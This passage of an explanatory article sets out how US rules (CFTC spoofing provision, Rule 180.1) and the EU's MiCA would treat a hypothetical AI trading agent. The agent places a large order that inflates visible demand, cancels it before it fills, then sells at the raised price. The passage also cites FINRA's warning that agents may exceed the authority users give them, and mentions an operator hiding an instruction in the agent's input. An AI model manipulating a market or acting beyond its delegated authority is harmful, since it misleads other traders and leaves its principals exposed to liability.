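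The CFTC has so far loosened its registration requirements for some software. In September its staff said they would not recommend action against developers for not registering as introducing brokers if they merely supply software that "passively enables" users to trade derivatives (Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking* gives the conditions). This description covers a wallet that passes on a customer's order, but probably not an agent that decides what to buy.

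Officials also differ in how much they will say about liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate". In November Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to tell senators who should be responsible when an agent makes an unauthorised bank transfer (FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*). Neither was discussing market manipulation, but manipulation cases would involve the same companies.

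FINRA warns brokers in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that the agents' decisions can be hard to trace. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told investment firms in 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. None of these statements explains how to prove what an agent, or the person behind it, intended.

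### The cooperative's trade under American and European rules

In the US, the cooperative's regulator would first have to determine which rules apply. The spoofing provision covers the 400-unit order only if the exchange is registered with the CFTC. On other exchanges, the regulator could use Rule 180.1 if the token is a commodity, or the securities rules if it is a security. The Clarity Act, a bill to settle how US law divides digital tokens between the CFTC and the SEC, failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to Mondaq.

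The regulator would then need to find a person with the required state of mind. If the operator typed the order, or hid an instruction in the agent's input, the case would resemble Coscia's. A missing trace for the order would suggest that someone had bypassed the agent, and the operator's own sales of the token at $101 would suggest a motive. The timing would be weaker evidence than in Coscia's case, because his small orders went through while the large ones were still visible, but the cooperative's agent sold minutes after its large order had disappeared. The regulator would have to show that the order's effect on the price lasted until the sale.

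If the operator proves that it never interfered and that the cooperative asked only for a good price, the spoofing provision probably doesn't apply, because no person intended to cancel the order. The tests on copies would still be strong evidence that the agent used the order to influence other traders. Rule 180.1 might apply if someone had seen the agent do this before and let it continue.

The case looks quite different under MiCA, assuming the token trades on an EU platform. The regulator could begin with the exchange's records. Suppose they show that buyers were seeking 200 units at close to the market price and sellers were offering 250 before the agent's order raised the visible demand to 600. The price then rose from $100 to $101, the order disappeared before anyone filled it, and the same account sold 40 units. These facts would support a finding that the order was likely to give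 a misleading signal, even though the cooperative gained only $40.

The cooperative could answer that the agent cancelled because it received bad news, which is a legitimate reason. To support this, the cooperative would need certified evidence that the news arrived after the order, and tests in which copies of the agent that never received the news kept the order open. If those copies cancelled whenever a seller appeared, the explanation would fail.

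The operator's proof that it didn't interfere could therefore leave a US regulator with no one to charge, but an EU regulator could still pursue the cooperative, whose account placed the order.
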